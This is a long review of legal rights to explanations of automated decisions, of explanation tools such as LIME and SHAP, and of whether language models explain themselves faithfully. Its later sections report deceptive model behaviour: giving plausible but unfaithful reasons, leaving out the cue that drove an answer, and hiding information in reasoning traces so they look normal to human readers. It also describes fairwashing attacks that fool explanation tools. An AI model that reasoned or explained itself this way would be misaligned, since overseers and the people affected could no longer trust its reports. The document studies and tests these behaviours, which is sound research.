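| California's rules on automated decisions, from January 1, 2027 | The business, on request, if software replaced or largely replaced human judgment in a significant decision | How the software processed the person's data and how the business used the result | The state privacy agency and the attorney general |

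The Consumer Credit Directive is harder to avoid than the GDPR. It applies whenever a lender uses automated processing in assessing a borrower, even if an employee approves what the software recommends. The borrower can also give her own view and ask the lender to review the decision. The minimum explanation that would comply is probably a short account of which data the software used, how they affected the assessment, and how much the assessment counted in the refusal. Each member country has to write the directive into its own law, so the details will vary.

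Article 86 of the AI Act covers more kinds of decision, including hiring, school admissions, credit and public benefits, but it requires less. An employer might write, "Our software ranked the applications, and a recruiter interviewed the top twenty. Yours ranked thirty-first." This describes the role of the system and arguably the main elements of the decision, but the applicant still does not know why she ranked thirty-first. A court could apply the stricter standard from CK's case and require the employer to give the reasons for the ranking, but no court has settled this yet. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

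The start date of Article 86 is also unclear. Most of the AI Act was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems of this kind to December 2, 2027. The postponement concerns the chapter that defines and regulates high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But a deployer can argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until the definition applies, which makes December 2027 the more realistic date.

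California's rules come close to the European Court's standard. The business must tell the person enough to understand how the software processed her data to produce its result, and how the business used that result. A minimal explanation that complies might be: "The software compared your test answers with those of our current staff and gave you 61 out of 100. We reject anyone below 70." However, the rules do not apply if a qualified person reviews the result, considers other information and has the authority to change the decision. They also bind only businesses covered by the state's privacy law (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). These are mainly businesses that earn more than about $26.6 million a year or handle data on at least 100,000 people or households.

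### Colorado's statute and its draft rules

Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), requires a deployer to send a notice after an adverse decision about a job, home, loan, school place, insurance policy or public benefit if software materially influenced the decision. This is an advantage over the European rights, which a person has to ask to use, because someone who doesn't know that software was involved won't think to ask.

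Under the statute, the notice must include a plain description of the decision and of the software's role in it, instructions for getting more information about the software and the data, and an explanation of the person's rights to correct errors and ask for a human review. It does not have to include reasons for the decision. A landlord could write, "We did not approve your application. An automated system scored it, and a member of staff considered the score," and use the same instructions and list of rights in every letter. Hospitals and other health-care organizations are exempt from most of the statute. For most decisions about patients, they need only give a general notice that they use "advanced technologies", and they can add it to their other notices on patients' rights.

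The legislature left the details to the state attorney general, whose office published a first draft in August 2026. That draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would turn the notice into a real explanation requirement by making deployers give the principal reasons specifically and accurately. A reference to "internal standards or policies" would not count. If a score was one of the reasons, the notice would have to include it. If the software had inferred something about the person, such as her social class from her job history and neighborhood, the notice would have to identify the inference and the data behind it. A deployer that could not accurately explain the principal reasons would be in breach. The CFPB took the same position on credit in its withdrawn 2022 circular.

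The draft's own examples are less strict. It accepts "credit score and length of employment" as specific enough, and even "health condition information". Its sample notices for different sectors vary a great deal in how informative they are. In one, an organization automatically denies a home buyer a grant because her income is above the program's $75,000 limit. She can check her income against the limit and knows what would have to change. In another, a private school rejects a child because of their middle school record and "inferences about your future academic performance" drawn from social media. The family can't tell which grades or posts counted against the child, or what the software concluded from them.

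According to the draft, the samples are only illustrations and deployers should not base their notices on them, so they are not a safe harbour. Deployers will probably copy them anyway, because the regulator's own wording is the safest text available. The weaker samples may then influence actual letters more than the rule does.

The draft would be more useful to people who suspect an error in their data. When someone asks for more information, the deployer would have to name every source of the personal data, including any data broker and the broker's own source. A tenant could then learn that a bad rental record came from a particular court database and ask for a correction.

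The department replaced this draft with an interim one on October 6 and must adopt final rules by January 1, 2027, so some of these details may change. The US Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, thinks the rules are still too strict. Crenshaw (2026) argues on its behalf in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that parts of the interim draft go beyond the statute, and asks for at least twelve more months to comply. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules.

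Even good rules would get very little enforcement. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the statute gives no one a new right to sue. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the 2026–27 budget year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an additional full-time employee. Until 2030, the attorney general must also give deployers 60 days to correct a violation before suing, unless the violation cannot be corrected or was deliberate or repeated. In the inequality from the first section, the penalty F is therefore zero the first time the state catches a careless deployer. According to Crenshaw, the department has also said that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, so a landlord who sends unverified reasons in good faith is unlikely to be sued.

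Colorado lets a deployer withhold a trade secret as long as it tells the person it is doing so, and nobody else has to examine the claim. CK's credit agency wanted much the same arrangement, but the Court of Justice required such companies to show the secret to a regulator or judge. It also ruled against an Austrian law that generally denied people access when a trade secret was at stake.

### Three places where disclosure fails

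The newest duties have no record of compliance yet, but two older American laws on AI do. Both require disclosures, but neither requires an explanation of an individual decision, so they are only indirect evidence of what will happen to explanations. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three gaps that cause disclosure laws to fail. The paper is about disclosure of AI training data, but duties to explain decisions can have the same gaps.

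The specification gap is the difference between what a law aims to achieve and what it requires organisations to disclose. Colorado's statute has this gap if it aims to help people contest decisions, because a description of the software's role gives them little to contest. The enforcement gap is the difference between what the law requires and what anyone checks. The impact gap remains even if the disclosure is complete and true, because readers may not understand it or may have no better option, so the discloser may not change its behaviour.

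Shen and colleagues find a large enforcement gap even in food labelling, the usual model for AI transparency. In 1994 the FDA tested random samples of food and found that the labels on 48% of products gave the wrong vitamin A and C content. Both the FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped such sampling. Food labels can change what shoppers buy, as they did with salad dressing, but they are often inaccurate.

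### New York's missing notices

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that screens people for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and publish a summary of the results. It must also notify candidates at least ten business days in advance and name the qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

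The audit compares how often the tool selects different groups. If it passes 50% of men and 35% of women, women have an impact ratio of 0.7 (35 divided by 50). American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 does not require the employer to act on a low ratio, and a rejected applicant learns nothing about her own case from the audit. The law therefore has a specification gap from the start as a way of helping applicants understand their rejections.

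In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for employers' audits and notices as a job applicant might. Of the 391 employers they checked, 18 had posted an audit (about 5%) and 13 had posted a notice (about 3%). This doesn't show that the other employers broke the law, because New York City's Local Law 144 covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means roughly that the tool's output outweighs every other factor or overrides people's conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify, and if they decide that none do, they don't have to post anything. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer that has posted nothing uses no such tool, has decided that its tool isn't covered, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

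Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but the published audits could also give a misleading picture of the tools in use, even if every audit is accurate. Employers have some freedom to decide whether the law covers them, and an employer that received a bad audit would have a strong reason to decide that it doesn't.

New York State's comptroller, who audits public agencies, later examined how the city enforced the law. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and received only two in the law's first two years. Of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaint line, 75% did not reach the right department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential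 violations among the same companies.

The two reviews covered the same companies, so the difference must come from how closely the reviewers looked or how they read the law. The low number of complaints doesn't show that employers complied, because applicants usually learn about the software from the notice. If an employer posts no notice, applicants are unlikely to know they have anything to complain about. The maximum fine is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one.

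### California's vague summaries

Most of the evidence from New York concerns missing disclosures. In California, the largest companies complied with AB 2013 but told readers very little. Since January 2026, the law has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data on their websites, including where the data came from and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information.

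Shen and colleagues examined what developers had posted when the law took effect. OpenAI posted a short document that described its sources as publicly available data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data (generated by AI). Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, in which it acknowledged that datasets "may include" copyrighted material and that some contain personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to cover every item the law lists, but Shen and colleagues judged even this not specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data. Another developer, xAI, sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets.

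OpenAI's sentence would also be true of most of its competitors, and it would still be true if the company added a million pirated books to its training data or removed them. A novelist cannot tell from either company's text whether a model was trained on her work. To find out, she would need a yes-or-no answer about a particular book, which the law does not require companies to give.

The law became vague during the legislative process. An early version required "a description" of the datasets. After technology companies and their lobbyists objected, legislators changed this to "a high-level summary" and accepted general ranges in place of exact figures. Developers can therefore publish very little and may still be complying with the law. Stricter enforcement would not close this specification gap.

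AB 2013 also has an enforcement gap. It names no enforcement agency, so the state attorney general will probably enforce it under a general unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Outsiders cannot verify statements this general by testing the model. A developer that names a pirated library in its summary also gives authors evidence for a copyright suit, which could cost it far more than the penalty for leaving the library out. In the inequality, the cost C of a true disclosure therefore includes the cost of lawsuits it may attract.

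An employer that explains a rejection faces a similar risk, because a specific and truthful reason may reveal discrimination. Deployers therefore have a motive to stay vague even when they could easily find the true reason.

### What nobody has measured yet

These cases provide much less evidence about the impact gap. Wright and colleagues found that New York's audits and notices were hard for ordinary job seekers to find and use, but neither they nor the comptroller measured whether the law made hiring fairer. The summaries under AB 2013 have existed for less than a year, and nobody appears to have shown that they changed how developers collect data.

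There is hardly any evidence on the outcomes of the explanation requirements themselves. By early December 2026, the Consumer Credit Directive had applied for about two weeks, and the duties in Colorado and California had not begun. The GDPR right has existed since 2018 and was interpreted more strictly in the February 2025 judgment, but no one seems to have measured how companies' explanations changed after that judgment, or counted how many people used an explanation to correct an error or reverse a decision.

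From January 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report each year how many cases the office filed and completed, how many deployers and developers received time to correct a violation, and how many of them failed to do so. The report does not have to cover how many notices deployers sent, whether the reasons in them were true, or how many people won a review.

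## What explanation software can tell a person about a decision

The newer laws assume that a deployer can find out why its software reached a result. When a model combines hundreds of inputs, nobody can find the reason just by inspecting the model, so deployers use a second program that runs altered versions of a case through it and records how the output changes. Three methods of this kind are common. They answer different questions about the same refusal, and none tests whether the refusal was right.

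### How the methods work

LIME uses a much simpler formula to describe how the model behaves around one applicant. The software creates thousands of artificial applicants by randomly altering her data and runs each through the model. It then fits a weighted sum of the inputs to the results, giving the most influence to the artificial applicants most like her. The weights in that sum are the explanation. A negative weight on existing debt means that, among people like her, more debt lowers the model's estimate. Because the alterations are random, two runs on the same applicant can give different weights.

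SHAP divides the credit or blame for one output among the inputs, using a rule from game theory for sharing revenue among partners. In an invented example, a model uses two inputs to estimate the chance that an applicant will repay a loan, and the lender approves anyone at 70% or above.

| Credit history | New credit cards | Estimated chance of repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Long | Few | 80% |
| Short | Few | 76% |
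| Long | Many | 74% |
| Short | Many | 50% |

An applicant with a short history and many new cards scores 50%, while a typical applicant, with a long history and few new cards, scores 80%. To divide up the 30-point difference, the software turns the typical applicant into the actual one, changing one input at a time, in every possible order. If history changes first, the score falls 4 points, then another 26 when the cards change. If the cards change first, the score falls 6 points, then another 24 when history changes. The software averages the two orders and attributes 14 of the 30 points to history and 16 to the cards. With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations, so general-purpose versions of the software try only a sample. They also compare the applicant with a group of other people instead of a single typical applicant.

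A counterfactual search looks for the smallest change to the applicant's data that would flip the decision. Here, having few new cards would raise her to 76%, and having a long history would raise her to 74%, so either change alone would get her the loan. She could not have worked this out from the SHAP values. If she took the 16 points as her gain from having few new cards, she would expect to reach 66% and be refused again.

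In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) applied LIME and a counterfactual search to a real case from a set of 1,000 German loan records. Their model had refused someone who asked to borrow 1,344. The search found that the model would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME's result was consistent with this. It gave the requested amount a positive weight (0.0614), which means that for applications similar to this one, asking for more money improves the chance of approval.

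Most people would expect the opposite. The case is extreme because the researchers picked the applicant who needed the smallest change of anyone the model refused. The model was also poor because they had let it grow without limit. It classified 68% of applicants correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct for 70%.

### An error somewhere nearby

The refused applicant now has good reason to think something is wrong with the model. Freiesleben and colleagues examine whether this is also a reason to reverse the refusal.

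A refusal can be wrong because the person would in fact have repaid. No lender can avoid every error of this kind, since it has to decide before it knows. A refusal can also be wrong given the applicant's data, which is a fairer standard to hold a lender to. Let x be her true data, p(x) the proportion of people with such data who would repay, and t the threshold that the lender has chosen. Given her data, the lender should approve her if

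p(x) > t

The lender doesn't know p and may not have her true data. It has a model that produces an estimate, q, and the data on file, z, so it approves her if q(z) > t. The decision is wrong given her data if this test gives a different answer from the one that uses p and her true data. That can happen because the model, the file, or both are inaccurate.

A simplified version of one of the researchers' examples shows why a counterfactual can't settle this. Suppose each applicant has a score from 0 to 100 that equals their percentage chance of repaying, so 20% of people who score 20 repay. The lender wants to approve only people whose chance is above 50%, but its faulty model predicts twice the true chance for everyone who scores below 50.

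A model estimates that a woman with a score of 20 has a 40% chance of repaying, and the lender refuses her. Her counterfactual is a score of 26, for which the model's estimate is 52%. She complains that the lender would have approved someone almost identical. She is right that this reveals an error, but the error is in the other person's favor, because someone with a score of 26 has only a 26% chance of repaying. A corrected model would refuse them both.

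The German applicant is in the same position. Either the model was wrong to refuse 1,344 or it would have been wrong to approve 1,382, and the explanation does not show which.

LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. Suppose the same faulty model also lowers its estimate as scores rise above 50, so that a score of 60 gets an estimate of 80% and a score of 70 gets only 60%. For someone with a score of 60, LIME correctly reports that a higher score lowers the estimate, which makes no sense for a lender. Yet the model correctly approves this person and everyone with a similar score, so the wrong estimates lead to no wrong decisions. The researchers prove that a LIME weight with the wrong sign shows at most that some estimate nearby is wrong, and only if LIME's simple formula fits the model closely enough.

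Both arguments also depend on the applicant's expectations being correct. People generally expect lenders to treat similar applicants alike, but a lender can rightly refuse a 17-year-old and approve an 18-year-old. They also expect a higher income to help, but a very high income may come from irregular self-employment.

### Evidence that justifies a reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that they think can justify reversing a lender's decision by the lender's own standards. Standard explanation software provides none of them.

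Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process. Different choices produce models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose a lender trains 100 such models and 30 of them would approve a certain applicant. If approval is the right decision, 70 models are wrong about her, and if refusal is right, 30 are, so at least 30% of the models are wrong about her either way.

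This is a weaker reason to reverse the refusal than the researchers suggest, because it measures how unreliable the lender's procedure is for her. The refusal may still be correct, and most of the models in this example agree with it. Disagreement on that scale seems a good reason to have a person review the case. The case for reversal would be stronger if only 10 of the 100 models refused her and the lender happened to use one of them. Agreement among the models proves little, because they all learned from the same data and may share its faults.

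An error in the data is much stronger evidence. If the woman who wanted a delivery van can prove that the lender counted a debt she had already cleared, and the model approves her once the figure is corrected, the lender can hardly defend the refusal without rejecting its own model's result. To argue this, she needs to see the data on file and learn how the model responds to the corrected figure. The researchers propose letting applicants run a limited number of altered applications through the model.

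The remaining kind is a relevant fact that was not among the model's inputs. A student whose work software has flagged as cheating might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. The researchers prove that ideal predictions based on more information lead to no more wrong decisions, on average, than those based on less, which gives a lender a reason to listen. But the lender has no model that includes the new fact, so the applicant has to persuade someone that it matters enough to change the decision.

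The researchers say the GDPR arguably gives Europeans rights to all this already, because it lets people challenge a fully automated decision and give their own point of view. They would read the right to an explanation as covering test runs and a figure for how much equally good models disagree. The Court of Justice did not require either in CK's case. Both would cost lenders money, and test runs could also expose trade secrets.

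### What counterfactuals are good for

Researchers originally recommended counterfactuals partly as advice, and they work better for that purpose. The German applicant can't prove that the refusal was wrong, but if the lender hasn't changed the model, the applicant can reapply for 1,382 and get the loan, even if the model is wrong.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) examines how far a counterfactual also helps someone challenge a past decision. It sets a lower standard of evidence than Freiesleben and colleagues do. Evidence counts if it shows a possibility of error serious enough to start a review, even if it would not be enough to overturn the decision.

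By that standard, a counterfactual can be powerful evidence of discrimination. If it tells a rejected job applicant that a white person with the same application would have got an interview, she may need nothing more. This doesn't contradict the proofs about nearby errors, because Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately left discrimination aside, and a lender can discriminate against someone even if it has estimated their chance of repayment perfectly.

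Counterfactuals that reveal discrimination rarely help people plan. Advice has to concern something a person can change, such as her savings, while evidence of discrimination usually concerns something she can't, such as her race or age. A lender that sends only useful advice may therefore never reveal whether its model discriminates.

A woman who isn't white may be refused an interview that she would have got as a white man, but not as a white woman or as a man of her own race. Finding such cases requires checking combinations of protected characteristics as well as each one separately. The number of checks roughly doubles with each added characteristic, so three characteristics require 7 checks and ten require 1,023.

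Recognizing other errors takes knowledge that most people lack. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a model predicts that a man is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual explanation is that he would not be if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets can cause fatigue through a lack of iron. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the usual link between diet and fatigue probably doesn't apply to him. He can make this argument only if he knows how diet, iron and his illness are connected.

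They consider counterfactuals an inefficient way to find mistakes in a person's file. If a bank has recorded someone's debts wrongly, it could show her the record and ask if it is correct. A counterfactual would help her find the error only if it happened to mention debt.

Huang and Grote would let people choose which changes to test, with help from case workers who know the law and the subject. They would limit the number of tests because repeated queries can reveal private data or let someone copy the model. This would be more useful than a single counterfactual chosen by the lender, but it would remove much of the cost advantage that made counterfactuals attractive. Huang and Grote don't say how much cost is reasonable.

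### Room to choose the answer

The lender usually decides which explanation to send, and it can often choose among several true ones. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Bob refuses Alice a loan and tells her that she would have got it with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. That is true, and she succeeds two years later, but it is also true that she would have got the loan immediately if she had been a man.

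Bob had claimed to prefer explanations that change as few facts as possible, so an auditor could in principle catch him breaking that rule, but this is difficult in practice. In one of the researchers' tests, a provider secretly avoided any explanation that involved sex, marital status or family relationship. An auditor who checked the first 10 cases against the provider's stated rule would have found nothing wrong, and only 8 of the first 100 would have exposed the provider.

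Random variation also hides the selection. The researchers ran 100 pairs of searches. In each pair, one search could change any fact, while the other could not change the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted search produced explanations with fewer changes on average, so the dishonest set looked better than the honest one. The researchers recommend standardizing the procedure and making it reproducible, since auditors can rarely detect the selection afterwards.

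SHAP gives the lender similar discretion because, as in a points-based scoring system, the main reason depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with. In the two-input example, the software compared the applicant with someone who had a long history and few new cards, and it assigned slightly more of the blame to her cards than to her history. If the lender compares her with people who have a long history and many new cards, she differs from them only in her history, so the software assigns all the blame to that.

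An explanation also depends on the method that produces it. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. In a separate survey on resolving such disagreements, 86% of responses described an arbitrary rule, such as using a favorite method, or admitted to not knowing what to do. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit-risk models, found that LIME and SHAP shared eight of their ten most important inputs overall but ranked them differently. Owning a home came first in LIME's ranking and eleventh in SHAP's. If the same happened for one applicant, a letter limited to four reasons would either begin with home ownership or leave it out, depending on the method used.

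Such disagreement doesn't prove that either method is faulty. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that methods often calculate different quantities, and that a disagreement is informative only if the methods' settings match. An applicant who receives one list of reasons can't tell which quantity the lender calculated.

Routine data preparation can change an explanation. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) left a model unchanged but replaced exact ages with age ranges before running SHAP. For one person, age fell from the most important input to the fifth. Merging racial categories could reduce the apparent importance of race to almost nothing. A lender worried about an age discrimination suit could therefore group ages until age seemed unimportant in its explanations, and each grouping would look like routine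 data preparation.

The newest study of this effect is partly reassuring. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, explained a model's results for 120 people with ages grouped in six different ways. Grouping changed the model's decision for 0.8% to 5.8% of them. For 45% to 94%, the SHAP value for age changed a lot while the decision stayed the same, but the ranking of inputs hardly changed. Since a refusal letter normally lists top factors without numbers, many letters would probably have stayed the same. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP when Patel repeated the same run, and in most cases grouping the ages changed LIME's result for age no more than repeating the run did. Patel used one model and did not search for the grouping that would hide the most, as a determined lender might.

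### Disguising a biased model

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers showed that a deployer could also make a discriminatory model look fair. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) traces this work. A 2019 paper called the practice fairwashing. In its method, the deployer builds a second model that looks fairer but makes nearly the same decisions as the biased one, then presents the second model as the explanation.

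In the best-known demonstration, Slack and colleagues in 2020 exploited the artificial applicants that LIME and SHAP create. Many of these applicants have combinations of traits that no real person has, so a program can learn to recognize them. The team's models used race or another protected characteristic for real people and a harmless input for artificial ones. LIME and SHAP then reported the harmless input as the most important. Work from 2022 found that fairwashing remains possible even when outsiders can see the model's decisions, if the auditor relies on explanations instead of inspecting the model itself.

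Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argued that a deployer whose interests conflict with an applicant's may not need a trick to give her an explanation she can't dispute. No single explanation of a complex model is uniquely correct, so the deployer has enough freedom to choose one that she can't challenge.

Defenses have improved since then. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated the 2020 attack on data about criminal defendants and found that some combinations of LIME and SHAP were substantially better at detecting the hidden bias. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) introduced a quality score for explanations. When it repeated the attack on data that included German loans, the correct explanation always scored higher than the misleading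 ones. Both studies tested defenses against an attack that was already known. A refused applicant can't use either defense, because she has only the refusal letter.

Bias can also stay hidden without any attempt to conceal it. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) describes a 2025 study of American mortgage data in which race seemed to matter little when researchers averaged SHAP-type values over all applications. A regulator who saw only that average would have missed that race was highly influential among applications for large loans.

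### Justifying the decision instead

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, concludes that technical explanation on its own is a "regulatory fiction", meaning that a company complies on paper while the consumer learns nothing she can act on. He argues that explanation methods were made to help developers find faults in their models. A borrower would need training to interpret a list of weights, and the weights may not accurately reflect how the model works.

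He thinks lenders should justify their decisions as judges do. A judge has to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that leads from them to the result. She isn't expected to report what went through her mind or which neurons fired. A lender's justification would cover the facts of the case, the legal and contractual rules, and the reasoning that connects them. It would also explain which data the lender used, why they were relevant, and how the score affected the decision.

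His criticism fits raw LIME and SHAP output well, but he overstates it by applying it to technical explanation in general. His evidence about users comes largely from studies in which lawyers and tax specialists, not refused borrowers, struggled with the output of such tools. Some technical explanations are also counterfactuals rather than lists of weights. An example is "We would have approved the loan if your repayments were $1,000 or less", which the woman who wanted the van could act on the same day.

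Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, are more optimistic about the tools. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties that the AI Act's explanation duties seem to require. SHAP got 5 for including only inputs that influence the result, and LIME got 2. SHAP also got 4 for resistance to manipulation, which looks generous after the 2020 attack. The researchers based the ratings on their judgment of published research, and they warn that the scores don't prove legal compliance. Their distinction between extracting information from a model and presenting it to a reader is a useful answer to Górski, because a bad presentation can ruin good information.

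The comparison with judges also has a weakness. A judge's private motives matter less because her written reasons have to support the judgment by themselves, and a higher court can overturn it if they don't. A lender has far more freedom to refuse people, and hardly anyone reviews its reasoning. It could therefore write a persuasive justification as false as the letter that blamed the woman's debts when she was refused because of her postcode.

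Górski's proposal would still add a justification, which explanation software can't provide. SHAP can show that the age of an applicant's car lowered her score, but the lender would have to argue that the car's age is a fair reason to refuse a loan. Some of the car lenders that the CFPB examined would have struggled to do this. A lender would therefore need both a technical check that the stated reason drove the decision and someone to defend that reason.

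Górski suggests that language models could write these justifications, using the case file and the output of explanation software. He acknowledges that such models can present false information as fact, and he is working on a layer of logical rules to constrain their output.

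## When an AI system writes its own explanation

Explanation software tests a model from outside, but anyone can ask a language model directly for its reasons. A lender could give such a model an applicant's file, ask for a decision and a letter explaining it, and have both within seconds. Górski wants language models to write up decisions that other software has made. In the lender's case, the same system makes the decision and explains it, so the letter is a self-explanation.

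An AI system's own explanation is much easier to read than a list of SHAP values, and the reader can ask follow-up questions. But a language model can write a convincing reason for a decision it had no part in, so a convincing explanation is weak evidence that the stated reason is the real one.

### Faithful and plausible accounts

Many language models write two texts about the same decision. The model first works through the problem in a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. It then writes an explanation for the reader, either with the answer or after it. The trace can influence the answer because the model takes in everything it has written each time it adds a word. An explanation that follows the answer can't have influenced it, but may still be accurate if the model has some access to how it decided.

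An explanation is faithful if it reflects what drove the decision, and plausible if it sounds convincing. If software refuses a woman's application because of her postcode but the letter cites her debts, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. A letter that cites the age of an applicant's car may be faithful, though many people would find it odd. Someone with only the letter can judge how plausible the explanation is but can't check whether it is faithful.

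A reasoning trace can be unfaithful even though the model writes it before the answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways a trace can fail. The model may settle on an answer as soon as it has read the question and then write reasoning that leads there. It may need the extra computation that comes with writing a trace, while the words have little to do with that computation. Or it may hide information in its choice of words, so that the trace looks normal to a human reader.

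Researchers need a different test for each failure. They test for reasoning made up afterwards by planting a hint in the question and checking whether the trace mentions it. They test whether the words matter by altering or removing parts of the trace and seeing if the answers get worse. They test for hidden information by rewording the trace without changing its meaning, which should not affect the answers unless the exact wording carried that information.

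### Why they could become a formality sooner

Nobody has studied AI systems' self-explanations over years of compulsory use, so the reasons to expect problems are inferences from how language models work and from what happened to older disclosures.

In the first section's invented example, giving a true explanation took a lot of work because somebody had to find the reason. With a language model, the lender can skip that work because the letter looks as if somebody had done it.

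A clerk who can't find the reason may leave the space blank, write something vague or ask a colleague, and any of these could alert a supervisor. A language model will normally supply four reasons if the form has room for four. Removing the clerk also weakens the telltale heart effect, because nobody at the lender has to learn about the postcode.

Training could make these problems worse. Developers train language models partly by having people or other models grade their output, then adjusting the model to produce more of what scored well. A grader can tell whether an explanation is clear, polite and believable, but usually not whether it is true, so the grades reward plausibility. A deployer could strengthen this effect by favoring the kinds of letter that bring no complaints. Lawyers made a similar selection when they copied notices that had survived an inspection. Their wording took years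 to spread through an industry, but one update to a popular model could change the letters of every lender that uses it.

### Predicting the next decision

In the first well-known tests of self-explanations, by Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and Chen and colleagues in 2025, researchers added a cue that pushed a model toward a particular answer, such as a remark that the user favored it. They then checked whether a model that followed the cue mentioned it. Models often gave some other reason instead. These studies showed that a fluent explanation can leave out the real cause of an answer.

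The method has since become much less useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that newer models are seldom swayed by such hints, so a model can pass the test without having become more faithful. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness" for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Mayne and colleagues test explanations without having to trick the model. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. The model first answers a case and explains its answer. The researchers then choose a similar case that differs in one or two facts. A second model sees both cases and the first model's answer to the original, and guesses how the first model will answer the changed case. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The first model then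 answers the changed case, and the researchers check each guess against that answer.

The researchers repeat this over many cases and calculate what they call the normalized simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% of the time with them. The gain is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.30. In 100 changed cases, the predictor makes 30 mistakes without explanations and 21 with them, so the explanations remove 30% of its mistakes. Dividing by the error rate without explanations makes results comparable between easy and hard predictions. A predictor that starts at 90% can improve by at most 10 points, and a rise from 90% to 93% also gives a gain of 0.30. A gain of 1 means that the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means that they did not help, and a negative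 gain means that they made the predictions worse.

The test would expose the false letter about the woman's debts if one of the changed cases gave her a different postcode. A predictor that had read the letter would predict another refusal, because her debts were the same, but the model would approve her. If all the changed cases kept her postcode, the letter might pass. A good score therefore applies only to the kinds of change the test included.

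Mayne and colleagues took their changed cases from real records, because invented changes can produce impossible people. An earlier method they tried produced a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause after 40.

### Results for 18 models

The study tested 18 models from five families, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The models had to judge, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, whether an employee would soon leave, or whether a person in the 1994 census earned more than $50,000. One set consisted of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Five models served as predictors, four of which were also among the 18 tested.

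| Model | Predictors right without explanation | Predictors right with explanation | Normalized gain | Cases in which all five predictors were wrong with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B (very small) | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

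On average, every model's explanations helped the predictors, with gains between 11% and 37%. This is good evidence that self-explanations contain useful information, but the predictors still got at least 17% of the cases wrong after reading them. Larger models did better than very small ones, but size made no clear difference among the leading commercial models.

The models also sometimes gave different answers to the same question, and no explanation can make random variation predictable. The researchers estimated the size of this effect for two models. For one of them, Qwen 3 32B, a predictor that knew the model's most likely answers perfectly could have reached a gain of about 78%, but the model's explanations achieved only 36%, so most of the shortfall had some other cause.

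A sensible explanation might help a predictor even if the model had no special information about itself. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. Models' own explanations helped more, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points depending on the family, even when the substitute came from a stronger model.

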